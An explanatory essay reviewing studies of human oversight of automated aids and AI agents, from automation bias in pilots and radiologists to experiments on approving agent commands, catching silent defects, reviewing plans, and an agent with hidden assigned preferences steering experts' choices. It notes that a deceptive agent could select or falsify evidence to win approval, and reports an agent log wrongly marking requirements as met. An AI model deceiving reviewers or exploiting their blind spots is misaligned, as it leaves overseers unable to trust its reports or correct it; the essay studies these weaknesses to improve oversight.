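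Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7. They gained about 11 correct responses on the events that the aid handled correctly and lost about 6 on the 12 events where it failed. If *w* is the share of events on which an aid fails, *g* the average gain when it is right and *l* the average loss when it fails, it improves accuracy as long as

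$$w < \frac{g}{g+l}.$$

Here *g* was about 0.13 and *l* about 0.52, so the aid would have been useful overall as long as it failed on fewer than about 20% of events. This estimate treats every mistake as equally serious. If the mistakes on the 12 failures had each been twice as serious as an ordinary mistake, the students would have been better off without the aid.

A second experiment, with 144 students, tested whether adding a co-pilot would reduce errors. The co-pilot shared the job of watching the instruments but also had to solve multiplication problems. Pairs made as many errors as people working alone, and adding the word "Verify" to every instruction didn't help. Explaining the two kinds of error in advance reduced the average number of wrong instructions followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but had no effect on omissions. A company that requires two signatures on each plan may therefore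 gain little if both signers are busy and each relies on the other.

Pilots, who might care more than students about a simulated aircraft, also made both kinds of error. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that holding pilots accountable didn't significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people anyway. Pilots also tended to "remember" expected signals that had not appeared. A reviewer's sincere statement that she checked a plan is therefore weak evidence that she did.

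In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of such experiments, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey trace both errors to attention. People stop checking an aid mainly when they are also doing other tasks, and trust influences where they cut back. Someone who trusts the aid looks less often at the gauges, and because usually nothing bad happens, they learn to look even less. They may then miss a problem that the aid fails to report, or follow a wrong instruction without consulting the gauge that contradicts it. They may even look at the gauge without taking in what it shows. The review found these effects in experts as well as novices, and practice alone didn't remove them.

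If this account is right, a reviewer with nothing else to do should catch more bad plans than one who reads them between meetings. Reviewers should also check less carefully after a long run of good plans, when they least expect a bad one.

### Wrong suggestions in medicine

Doctors have years of training in their own field and much more at stake in it than students in a simulator. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

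The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the automated suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. These figures also give a false alarm rate, because a radiologist who rates a mammogram wrongly after a correct suggestion has rejected good advice.

| Experience | Right suggestions rejected | Wrong suggestions corrected | Correct over the 40 mammograms |
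|---|---|---|---|
| Least | 20% | 20% | 62% |
| Moderate | 19% | 25% | 64% |
| Most | 18% | 46% | 71% |

The last column weights the results by the number of right (28) and wrong (12) suggestions. A radiologist who accepted every suggestion would have scored 70%, and only the most experienced group did better, by very little. The least experienced rejected right suggestions as often as they corrected wrong ones. They couldn't tell which suggestions to distrust, which is a different problem from being too trusting in general.

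The table slightly understates how often radiologists detected wrong suggestions, since some may have rejected a wrong suggestion but chosen another wrong rating. Few products would stay on the market if 30% of their suggestions were wrong. The comparison also leaves out how these radiologists would have rated the same mammograms without advice. If they would have rated many of them wrongly anyway, the suggestions did less harm than the figures imply.

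*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, describes another experiment, this one with an unaided baseline. Wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals significantly less accurate than they were without it, while correct advice helped them greatly. The review also says that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify. This is a problem for plan review, because it is usually harder to find out whether a six-month plan will work than to look again at an X-ray.

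Experience seems to reduce automation bias, though the evidence is limited. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation of breast-cancer assessment, residents with more training had about 91% lower odds of automation bias. Only 20 residents took part, and they read written cases instead of images.

Advice from a language model is closer to a proposed plan because it comes as fluent prose with reasons. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, in which 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They had all taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Every doctor could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations for the cases, but for half of the doctors, the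 researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Other doctors scored the answers without knowing which participants had received the erroneous advice.

Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for their reasoning, against 73.3% for doctors whose advice was flawed in three of the six cases. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. If the errors did harm only where they occurred, the second group still got about 62% of the three flawed cases right. These doctors did not follow the model blindly, and consulting it was optional. But this trial also had no unaided group, so part of the difference is the benefit of good advice that the second group didn't receive.

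Qazi, Ali and colleagues (June 2026) reported a larger trial in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two doctors with AI training assessed six cases with the help of ChatGPT-5.1, and three of its recommendations again contained deliberate, serious errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

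The ratings were the average judgement of three language models from different families. These models were well placed to spot the inserted errors because they hadn't made them. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, other models may share it, and then a green light would make the doctor more confident in a wrong answer.

### Good advice that people reject

People also reject advice they should take. In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley call overreliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse". Bainbridge knew of a plant where operators on the night shift switched the process to manual unless managers were present. She also cited a study in which operators left most decisions to the computer when they had little to do but overrode it far more often when they were busy. Parasuraman and Manzey's account would suggest the opposite. A busy person who must act may fall back on the method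 they know best, whether trusting the computer or doing the job by hand.

Seeing a machine make mistakes can make people less willing to use it, even when they make more mistakes themselves. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's. People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, including many who had seen it beat the human forecaster. Similarly, an engineer who reviews AI plans could reject many good ones after a single well-publicised disaster caused by an AI plan.

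Doctors given a strong language model may also get little from it. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024) randomised 50 American doctors to diagnose written cases with or without one. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% for doctors with the model and 74% for those without it, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Doctors rejecting the model's advice doesn't explain all of this gap, because the doctors decided what to ask, while the researchers wrote the prompts for the model's own attempt. Still, the doctors would probably have done better if they had entered each case in the researchers' prompt and copied the answer.

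*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI scored 0.23 standard deviations lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. They scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people working alone, so people usually benefited from the AI's help but usually didn't improve on what it did by itself.

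When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, adding people made its results worse by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task also know better when to trust their own judgement. They found losses mainly in decision tasks and better results when people and AI created something together, though only about a tenth of their comparisons involved creative tasks.

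This is strong evidence against the idea that giving a person the final say is enough to improve a more capable planner's choices. It is weaker evidence against using a person as a safeguard, because most such experiments measure accuracy, which treats all errors alike. In the first section's example, 98% of the company's decisions would be right if it approved every plan, but only 89% are right when the reviewer checks the plans, because she refuses so many good ones. Researchers who measured only accuracy would conclude that she made things worse, even if the harmful plans she stopped would have done far more damage than her needless refusals.

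### Aids that improved results

Large trials in real clinics are more favourable to AI assistance than the laboratory experiments. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, software estimated the risk of cancer and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read each mammogram, except for those with the highest risk, which two radiologists read.

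Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and did so without raising more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common, although that difference could be due to chance. Interim results had shown that using AI cut reading work by 44%.

These results are compatible with those of Dratsch and colleagues, because the Swedish trial measured how well radiologists and software performed together, not how many of the software's errors the radiologists caught. If the software was right often enough, the radiologists could have found more cancers even while catching fewer of its errors than an independent reader would. The students in Skitka's simulator also did better overall while missing events they would otherwise have seen. Overall performance matters most for a screening programme, but the errors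 that get through matter more for a company worried about the one plan in a thousand that would ruin it.

Another large trial tested AI as a check on doctors. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes software that read heart traces and warned doctors about patients at high risk of death. Researchers randomised 15,965 patients under the care of 39 doctors. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the group with warnings had died, compared with 4.3% in the group without, a difference of about seven deaths per 1,000 patients. To save lives, the doctors only had to look again at patients they might have overlooked, and an unnecessary second look did little harm. They didn't have to find the software's mistakes. The trial is therefore better evidence for using AI to warn a reviewer about a plan than for using a reviewer to catch the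 AI's errors.

### From single recommendations to whole plans

Most of these experiments asked people to judge one recommendation at a time. *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994), an older study, tested whole plans. It gave 30 airline pilots four simulated flights that had run into bad weather and asked them to decide what the aircraft should do. Ten pilots drew their own routes on a map, and the computer worked out the fuel and timing. Another ten could also ask the computer for a route that met conditions they set. For the last ten, the computer suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem.

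In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, Smith, McCoy and colleagues compared three designs of a planning tool, each used by ten pilots. For a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the computer's first suggestion was poor because it treated the weather forecast as certain and sent the aircraft between two severe thunderstorms that might grow together. Four of the ten pilots who were automatically shown this route chose it, as did three of the ten who could ask for routes. One of the ten who drew their own routes came up with it too. The paper states that the automatic design "caused four times as many pilots" to accept a poor plan. That claim is too strong for a comparison of four pilots with one, because a gap at least this large would appear about 30% of the time even if the design made no difference.

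Of the ten pilots who were automatically shown the computer's suggested route, nine worked out alternatives in detail, compared with five of those who drew their own routes. Several considered a better route to the west but rejected it solely because moderate turbulence was forecast near the end. They then returned to the computer's route without asking how reliable the forecast was. At least one said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route.

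These pilots put more effort into finding faults in the alternatives than in the computer's plan, which they treated as the option left once the others had failed. An engineer could make the same mistake by rejecting a slower migration because it costs more, then approving the agent's plan without asking which errors its row counts would miss.

The computer's plans were also often better than the pilots' own. On another flight, of the ten pilots who drew their own routes, three never looked at the winds, and four chose a southern route that used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer than the northern one. Of the 20 pilots with a route-finding computer, 19 went north. If the pilots had ignored the computer to avoid its errors, they would have lost this benefit. They needed instead to notice that the Cheyenne route depended on a forecast in a way the other didn't.

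The closest match to plan review is a small study of pilots whose computer accounted for only fuel, time and weather. Like the larger experiments, it found that a suggestion affects how people search for problems, even when they are experienced professionals. The larger experiments' detection rates don't carry over to plans, because rating a mammogram is a fairly well-defined task and judging most plans is not. A plan's reviewer can also ask for changes instead of accepting or refusing it. Even the medical trials are simpler than the work they represent. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) notes that most randomised evidence comes from fixed written cases or structured tasks, not from consultations in which the doctor is still gathering information.

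A plan's reviewer may have more time than Skitka's students and more freedom to question assumptions, which should help, but she will seldom have evidence as reliable as their gauges. The students could have caught every wrong instruction by checking the gauges elsewhere on the screen, yet they still followed most of those instructions. An engineer who doubts an agent's plan often has to rely on tests and a summary that the agent wrote. These experiments also didn't test deliberate deception. A deceptive agent could select or falsify the evidence it shows, so even a reviewer who checked all of it might approve the plan.

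## Experiments on people who review the work of AI agents

Reviewing an AI agent involves more work than reviewing the flight computers and diagnostic software in those experiments. An agent may ask for permission dozens of times in one session, then hand over finished work that nobody watched it do. Researchers have recently begun to test people in this role by planting or selecting errors beforehand and counting how many the reviewers catch.

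### One dangerous command

The largest experiment compared people with Claude Code's auto mode, the automated check that Anthropic made the default in August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Each worked with the agent in a test environment and approved or refused its actions. Partway through the session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

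The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, a detection rate of 13.6%. The automated check is a classifier that looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. It blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
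|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Having a person check whatever the classifier allows would raise the detection rate from 89.0% to just 89.6%, because the testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. They would have refused about 16 if their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's. People can evidently share blind spots with a classifier, much as Drexler's AI critics might share them with one another.

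Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result because it supported a change to the company's product. Anthropic also designed the classifier to stop destructive commands, so a test made up of such commands favored the classifier. These facts could explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it. Even if people caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still catch fewer than half as many as the classifier.

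The testers also had little to lose. They weren't working on their own projects, and someone who approves a destructive command in a test environment may reasonably think it can't hurt anyone. The engineer in the migration example would presumably look harder at a command that deleted her own customers' records, but the experiment can't show how much harder. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves, which makes sense only if reviewers do much better there than the testers did.

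Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for either the testers or the classifier in this experiment, so the classifier may simply have been strict. Some automated checks do block many harmless commands. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) pairs each dangerous task in one test set with a safe twin that has the same request and command but a harmless tool behind it. Automated checks that relied on the text blocked dangerous commands and their safe twins alike. A check that ran each command first and judged its effects blocked only 1% of the safe twins. A person who sees only the command's text can't tell the twins apart either.

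Still, the classifier was almost certainly the better judge of these particular commands, although the margin is unknown. As a rough calculation, suppose the testers refused 3% of harmless commands, the share of permission requests that Claude Code users refuse in ordinary work. Their skill would then be about 0.8 on the *d′* measure from the first section. The classifier would be no more skilled than that only if it blocked about two-thirds of harmless commands, and few people would keep using an agent that it interrupted so often.

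### Approval fatigue

The testers seemed to develop approval fatigue. Their detection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

But fatigue explains few of the misses. If every tester had kept refusing dangerous commands at the early rate of 17%, they would have refused about 179 instead of 143 and still let the other 874 through. Shortening sessions alone would therefore leave the detection rate very low. Making prompts rarer might help more if people then read each one properly, but this experiment didn't test that.

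Some of the decline may have another cause. Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random position. If it didn't, testers who clicked through quickly may have been more likely to reach it after many other prompts, and they might have missed it at any position. The missing false alarm rate also makes the decline harder to interpret. If testers late in a session still refused 3% of harmless commands, a detection rate of 5% would mean they could barely tell dangerous commands from harmless ones. If they had almost stopped refusing harmless commands, they may have kept some of that skill but become more willing to approve commands.

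Many users respond to frequent prompts by switching them off, which reduces their detection rate to zero. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 user reports and finds that human review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these, the agent's actions ran with automatic approval, which some users had chosen to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 reports, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. These reports can't show how often review fails, since people seldom report a prompt that worked.

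Developers who carefully review an agent's code may still approve its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. This is risky because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions this way more often than those who didn't, perhaps because heavy users both hear of more incidents and face more prompts. The survey relies on self-reports, so it can't show how many bad actions developers let through.

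### Finished work that passes its checks

A person who reviews only finished work faces fewer interruptions, but the work may look right when it isn't. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks each. Most rated their own skill as intermediate. A coding agent wrote each function, and the participants could read it, edit it, run it on their own examples or question the agent before submitting it. Two of the six functions were correct. Two had a fault that made the supplied checks fail, and a comment pointing it out. The other two had a silent defect that broke one of the task's requirements but passed the checks. The instructions warned all participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

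The participants repaired 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. They rarely relied on the supplied checks alone, but much of their extra checking could not have revealed the defect:

| How far the participant got | Cases, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the supplied checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
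| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Repaired it | 26 |

The other two repairs came from a generic check and from reading the code. In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again, or asking the agent to check its work, might not reveal the error. A participant who tried a charge with an equal refund would see it at once, because the balance should have been zero, but it was hard to think of that test. In five cases, participants produced evidence of a defect and then misread it.

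In 34 of the 43 cases where a defect survived, participants still rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Neither their gaze, tracked by smart glasses, nor their heart rate and breathing, recorded by a watch, reliably distinguished the defects they repaired from those they missed. Time was more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 on tasks where they missed it, although some of the extra time presumably went on the repair. They also spent a larger share of the successful tasks not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

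Unlike Anthropic's testers, these participants improved as they went on. They repaired 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three. Between the two rounds, they saw how their first solutions had done, so they learned that the agent's work could pass its checks and still be wrong. Anthropic's testers saw only ordinary prompts before the dangerous one. Practice may also account for some of the improvement.

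A visible failure may help reviewers only briefly. Participants repaired 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and overall, participants caught 40% of silent defects after a visible failure and 39% of those before it. Dissanayake and colleagues treat the pattern as suggestive. The 39% average depends heavily on which defects they chose, because the rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Participants could repair code but not simply accept or reject it, so the experiment has no ordinary false alarm rate.

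People also make this mistake with office work. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, asked 20 regular users of AI agents to judge whether an agent had completed jobs such as screening CVs or sorting customer reviews. Every run contained an error. In some runs the agent had ignored part of the prompt, and in others the prompt misstated the job. With an ordinary chat interface, participants judged correctly in 7 of 23 sessions. One who missed an error explained that the job seemed to have worked because the folder had held three CVs and the final sheet had three entries, which is the same reasoning an engineer uses when counting rows to check a database migration.

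Participants who could also see a diagram of the agent's steps judged correctly in 15 of 23 sessions. The diagram was most useful when the error changed its shape, for example when a branch was missing because the agent never wrote to a third sheet. It helped less when the agent had accepted a fictional place as a European location. But every run was a failure, so the diagram may have raised accuracy by making people more suspicious as well as more perceptive. Participants who looked only at the output were right in 1 of 10 sessions, while those who compared it with another source, such as the original prompt, were right in 17 of 23.

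Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also included correct work, so their results include both a detection rate and a false alarm rate. They ran three studies using the web agent Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants ran the agent themselves. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

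The second study compared three ways to summarise what an agent had done. Participants who saw a flowchart of its steps caught 39% of wrong answers, while those who saw a list of requirements and assumptions caught 65%. Each summary came with different questions, which may explain part of the difference. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. This is a bad sign for plan review, because the proposed process is nearly all that a reviewer can see before work begins.

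For the third study, the researchers built an interface that listed requirements and assumptions and linked each to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the old interface for four and the new one for the other four. The new interface cut the average time they took to identify a wrong answer from 271 seconds to 230. Accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, too small a change to mean much in a study of this size.

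The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. Accuracy was slightly higher with the new interface only because they rejected no correct answers, compared with two with the old one. When participants missed an error, their confidence averaged 4.8 on a seven-point scale with the new interface and 3.6 with the old. Green ticks may have contributed to this difference, because the new interface showed one beside a requirement when the agent's log wrongly recorded that requirement as met.

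### Plans that looked trustworthy

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) comes closest to testing plan review itself. The researchers recruited 248 people online to do six everyday tasks, such as setting alarms and booking flights, with an agent in a simulated environment. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. It wrote a plan in numbered steps, then turned each main step into one action. The researchers chose three tasks for which the plan was correct and three for which it was flawed. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and some could do neither. All said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

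The 127 people who couldn't edit the plans provide the cleanest measure, because they all judged the same plans. Averaged over the tasks, they distrusted 13% of the flawed plans and 13% of the correct ones, so their *d′* was about zero, meaning they did no better than guessing.

That result is weaker evidence against human reviewers than it seems, because a plan's correctness didn't determine whether it would work. Without human involvement, the flawed plan for repaying a credit card led to the right result 78% of the time. The correct plan for a trip to Japan did so only 6% of the time, because the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Someone who distrusted the trip plan was probably right about the outcome, but the researchers counted that answer as a mistake.

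One task avoids this problem. The user wanted to buy euros in one transaction and sell dollars in another, but the plan put both into a single step. The agent could take only one action per step, so it always missed a transaction and the plan never worked. The tutorial had explained the one-action limit to everyone, but between 80% and 89% of the people who saw the unedited plan trusted it.

People who could edit this plan raised its success rate from zero to between 10% and 13%. But people also edited plans that needed no changes. In the alarm task, the agent's original plan led to the right result 95% of the time when nobody intervened. When people could edit the plan but not supervise the actions, the figure fell to 75%. A false alarm rate wouldn't count this kind of harm, because these reviewers accepted a good plan after making it worse rather than refusing it.

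Planted errors would give researchers more control over what is wrong with a plan. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tests prompts that make reviewers think first. Its plans for writing tasks contain an unnecessary step, a wrong step or steps in a bad order. Each task has its own type of error, though, so it would be hard to tell whether people missed an error because of its type or because of the task.

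### Plan review compared with action approval

He and colleagues' experiment also allows a direct comparison between the two kinds of review, since the same agent did the same tasks in every group:

| What people could do | Correct results, averaged over six tasks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| Edit the plan | 47% |
| Approve or correct each action | 53% |
| Both | 56% |

These averages don't differ reliably, but they combine tasks on which the two kinds of review had very different effects. In the currency task, the plan had no step for the second transaction, so the agent never asked anyone to approve it, and the success rate stayed at zero with action approval. In the trip task, the plan was already correct, and people could catch the unsuitable itinerary only when the agent chose it. Action approval raised the success rate there from 6% to 23%.

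A reviewer who sees only an agent's actions may never learn what the plan left out, and one who sees only the plan can't catch mistakes in its execution. Such mistakes were common, with 235 of the 717 cases that had a top-rated plan still ending in a wrong result. He and colleagues conclude that involving people in execution helped more consistently than involving them in planning. Their data fit this conclusion, but approving actions had a statistically clear benefit only on the trip task.

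The other experiments differ in too many ways for a fair contest between kinds of review, though their results give some idea of the range:

| Experiment | What people judged | Bad ones caught | Good ones rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Single commands | 14% | Not reported |
| He and colleagues | Whole plans, unedited | 13% | 13% |
| Wu, Wang and colleagues | Finished office tasks, chat interface | 30% | No good ones included |
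| Dissanayake and colleagues | Finished code with silent defects | 39% | Not measured |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Finished answers, old interface | 54% | 8% |

People did best with finished work, which they could compare with the original request or test for themselves. The last row corresponds to a *d′* of about 1.5, almost the same as that of the invented reviewer in the first section. But this estimate is based on 24 wrong answers, so the true detection rate could easily be anywhere from a third to nearly three-quarters.

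Action approval may also be at a disadvantage because of how companies present requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that people usually get the fullest information about file edits and whole plans, while most command prompts show one raw line. Anthropic's testers might have caught more if the prompt had explained what the command would do. Claude Code's users refuse plans much more often than single commands, though they may not be refusing the right plans.

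Another option is to set rules in advance. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved each action, some relied on an automated reviewer, and others wrote policies about which consequences to allow. The written policies blocked less overreach than either alternative. People also explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions as they came up. Writing a policy differs from reviewing a plan, but both require people to foresee what an agent might do wrong, which these participants found difficult.

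Nobody in these experiments reviewed a long plan. The tasks in *Plan-Then-Execute* needed only a few actions each, and the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* checked one function at a time. A plan to reorganise a hospital might run to forty pages, with a mistake on page 3 that matters only because of something on page 31. Reviewers might well do worse on such a plan, because there would be more text to read and more ways for two reasonable steps to conflict. But they might also have a week to review it and several colleagues to help, which none of these participants had.

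Expertise probably helps. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the seven advanced programmers repaired 57% of silent defects, while the six beginners repaired 17%. But these groups are tiny, and knowing Python well is different from knowing a particular company's systems. An engineer who has run a database for ten years might spot a dangerous plan immediately, or she might approve it faster because it resembles fifty others that went well.

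The stakes were low in all of these experiments. He and colleagues paid a bonus of five pence for each high-quality plan or correct result, and one of the programmers said that a serious task would have made them check more. That is plausible, but serious errors may also be harder to notice. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users to rate different ways agents go wrong, and the failures they considered most severe were also those they thought hardest to notice. These ratings are users' impressions and don't measure how often people detect the failures. A company could measure detection rates by planting harmless decoys in its engineers' own work, as security teams do with fake phishing emails, and also recording how often the engineers refuse ordinary requests.

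## Studies of judgement calls and of predicting which plans will work

Companies can plant decoys only where they know which answer is wrong, and for much of a real plan, nobody knows this at the time of review. When several options are defensible, researchers have looked at whether the person or the agent really chooses between them. When a plan's merit depends on its results, they have compared reviewers' ratings with those results.

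### An agent with randomly assigned preferences

People usually assume that an expert who hands work to an AI agent still makes the decisions that matter, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026). Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial with 50 people experienced in causal inference, which uses statistics to work out what causes what. Each spent about an hour using Claude Code to evaluate an advisory service that a fictional farming cooperative offered its members. They had to estimate how much the service raised productivity, then recommend extending it to every farm or ending it. The cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3–4%.

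On the way, the analysts faced four choices of method. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences between farms | Compare how farms changed over time |
| Which farms to assess | All members | Only farms enrolled in the service |
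| How to weight them | By production | Each farm equally |
| What to recommend | Extend the service | End it |

A competent analyst could defend either option in each row, but the choice can change the result. For example, if the service raised yields by persuading farmers to buy more fertiliser, it would look better per hectare than per dollar.

For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted that view. On the four choices of method, participants went with the agent's preference 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. If nobody deliberately went against the agent, the coin flip determined about 72% of the choices, and participants matched the agent by chance on half of the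 remaining 28%.

Many of them probably had no opinion to begin with. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, says that the agent stated its preference before the participant took a position in 77% of decisions. In 39%, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Even participants who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

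Afterwards, participants could usually say correctly what they had chosen, and over half considered the recommendation more their own work than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. None suspected that somebody had assigned the agent's preferences. People can also fail to acknowledge what influenced them when no AI is involved. An article in The Transmitter describes an experiment in which altered listing prices influenced estate agents as heavily as they influenced students. The students admitted this, while the estate agents largely insisted that they had relied on professional judgement.

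The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Its preference shifted the recommendation by 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). A trial of this size would miss a true 17-point effect more often than not, so the result is only weak evidence that analysts kept control of the recommendation. They may also have lost some control earlier, when the methods were chosen. In an unplanned analysis, the four coin flips about method correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Presumably the choices of method pushed the estimated gain above or below the board's threshold.

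Fifty participants are enough to establish an effect as large as 72 points but too few to show who resists it. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that research experience, education and trust in AI each made no reliable difference to the agent's influence, but a group this small could easily fail to reveal a moderate benefit of experience. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Late registration leaves room to choose an analysis that suits the early data, but no reasonable choice would turn a true effect of zero into 72 points. It is a greater concern for the smaller estimates, and the 82% figure most needs replicating because the plan did not include it.

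The trial may also exaggerate what happens in ordinary work. The researchers had told the agent to take sides, the data were synthetic, and the analysts knew the statistical methods but not farming. Nearly a third of them had at most two years of experience in analysis. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) finds that people made about 70% of the planning decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Most of those people presumably had their own project and some idea of what they wanted. However, an AI classifier read the sessions and assigned each decision to the person or the agent. It could easily credit a person with a choice they made only because the agent had argued for it, a mistake the trial's participants made about their own choices.

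### Whether deferring on a close call is a failure

These analysts may have done nothing wrong. If two options are equally good, accepting the agent's choice does no harm and saves time. The agent also improved their work. According to IT之家, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. A cooperative that mainly wanted to avoid blunders should prefer an analyst who uses the agent. The trial also can't measure how often analysts catch bad recommendations, because neither option was bad. Herdagdelen and colleagues point out that researchers normally define overreliance as accepting a wrong recommendation.

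But two defensible options can serve different people. Weighting farms by production gives large farms more influence over the result than weighting all farms equally. The board might care a great deal which option its analyst chose, and it would read the signed report as the analyst's own judgement, even if the choice came from a coin flip that took no account of the members' interests.

The problem grows when many people use the same agent. KIberblick reports that an agent with no assigned preference chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Suppose ten analysts each make one of these choices independently, with both options equally popular. The chance that at least nine agree is about 2%. If all ten use agents that favour the same option, and each analyst follows the agent 86% of the time, the chance is about 58%. A board that commissioned ten reports would take this agreement for strong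 evidence, although most of it came from one model. An agent without instructions to take sides may be less persuasive, so 58% is probably too high, but sharing an agent would clearly still make agreement more likely. Herdagdelen and colleagues are particularly worried about research on AI safety, where AI systems' preferences could settle questions about how to keep those systems safe.

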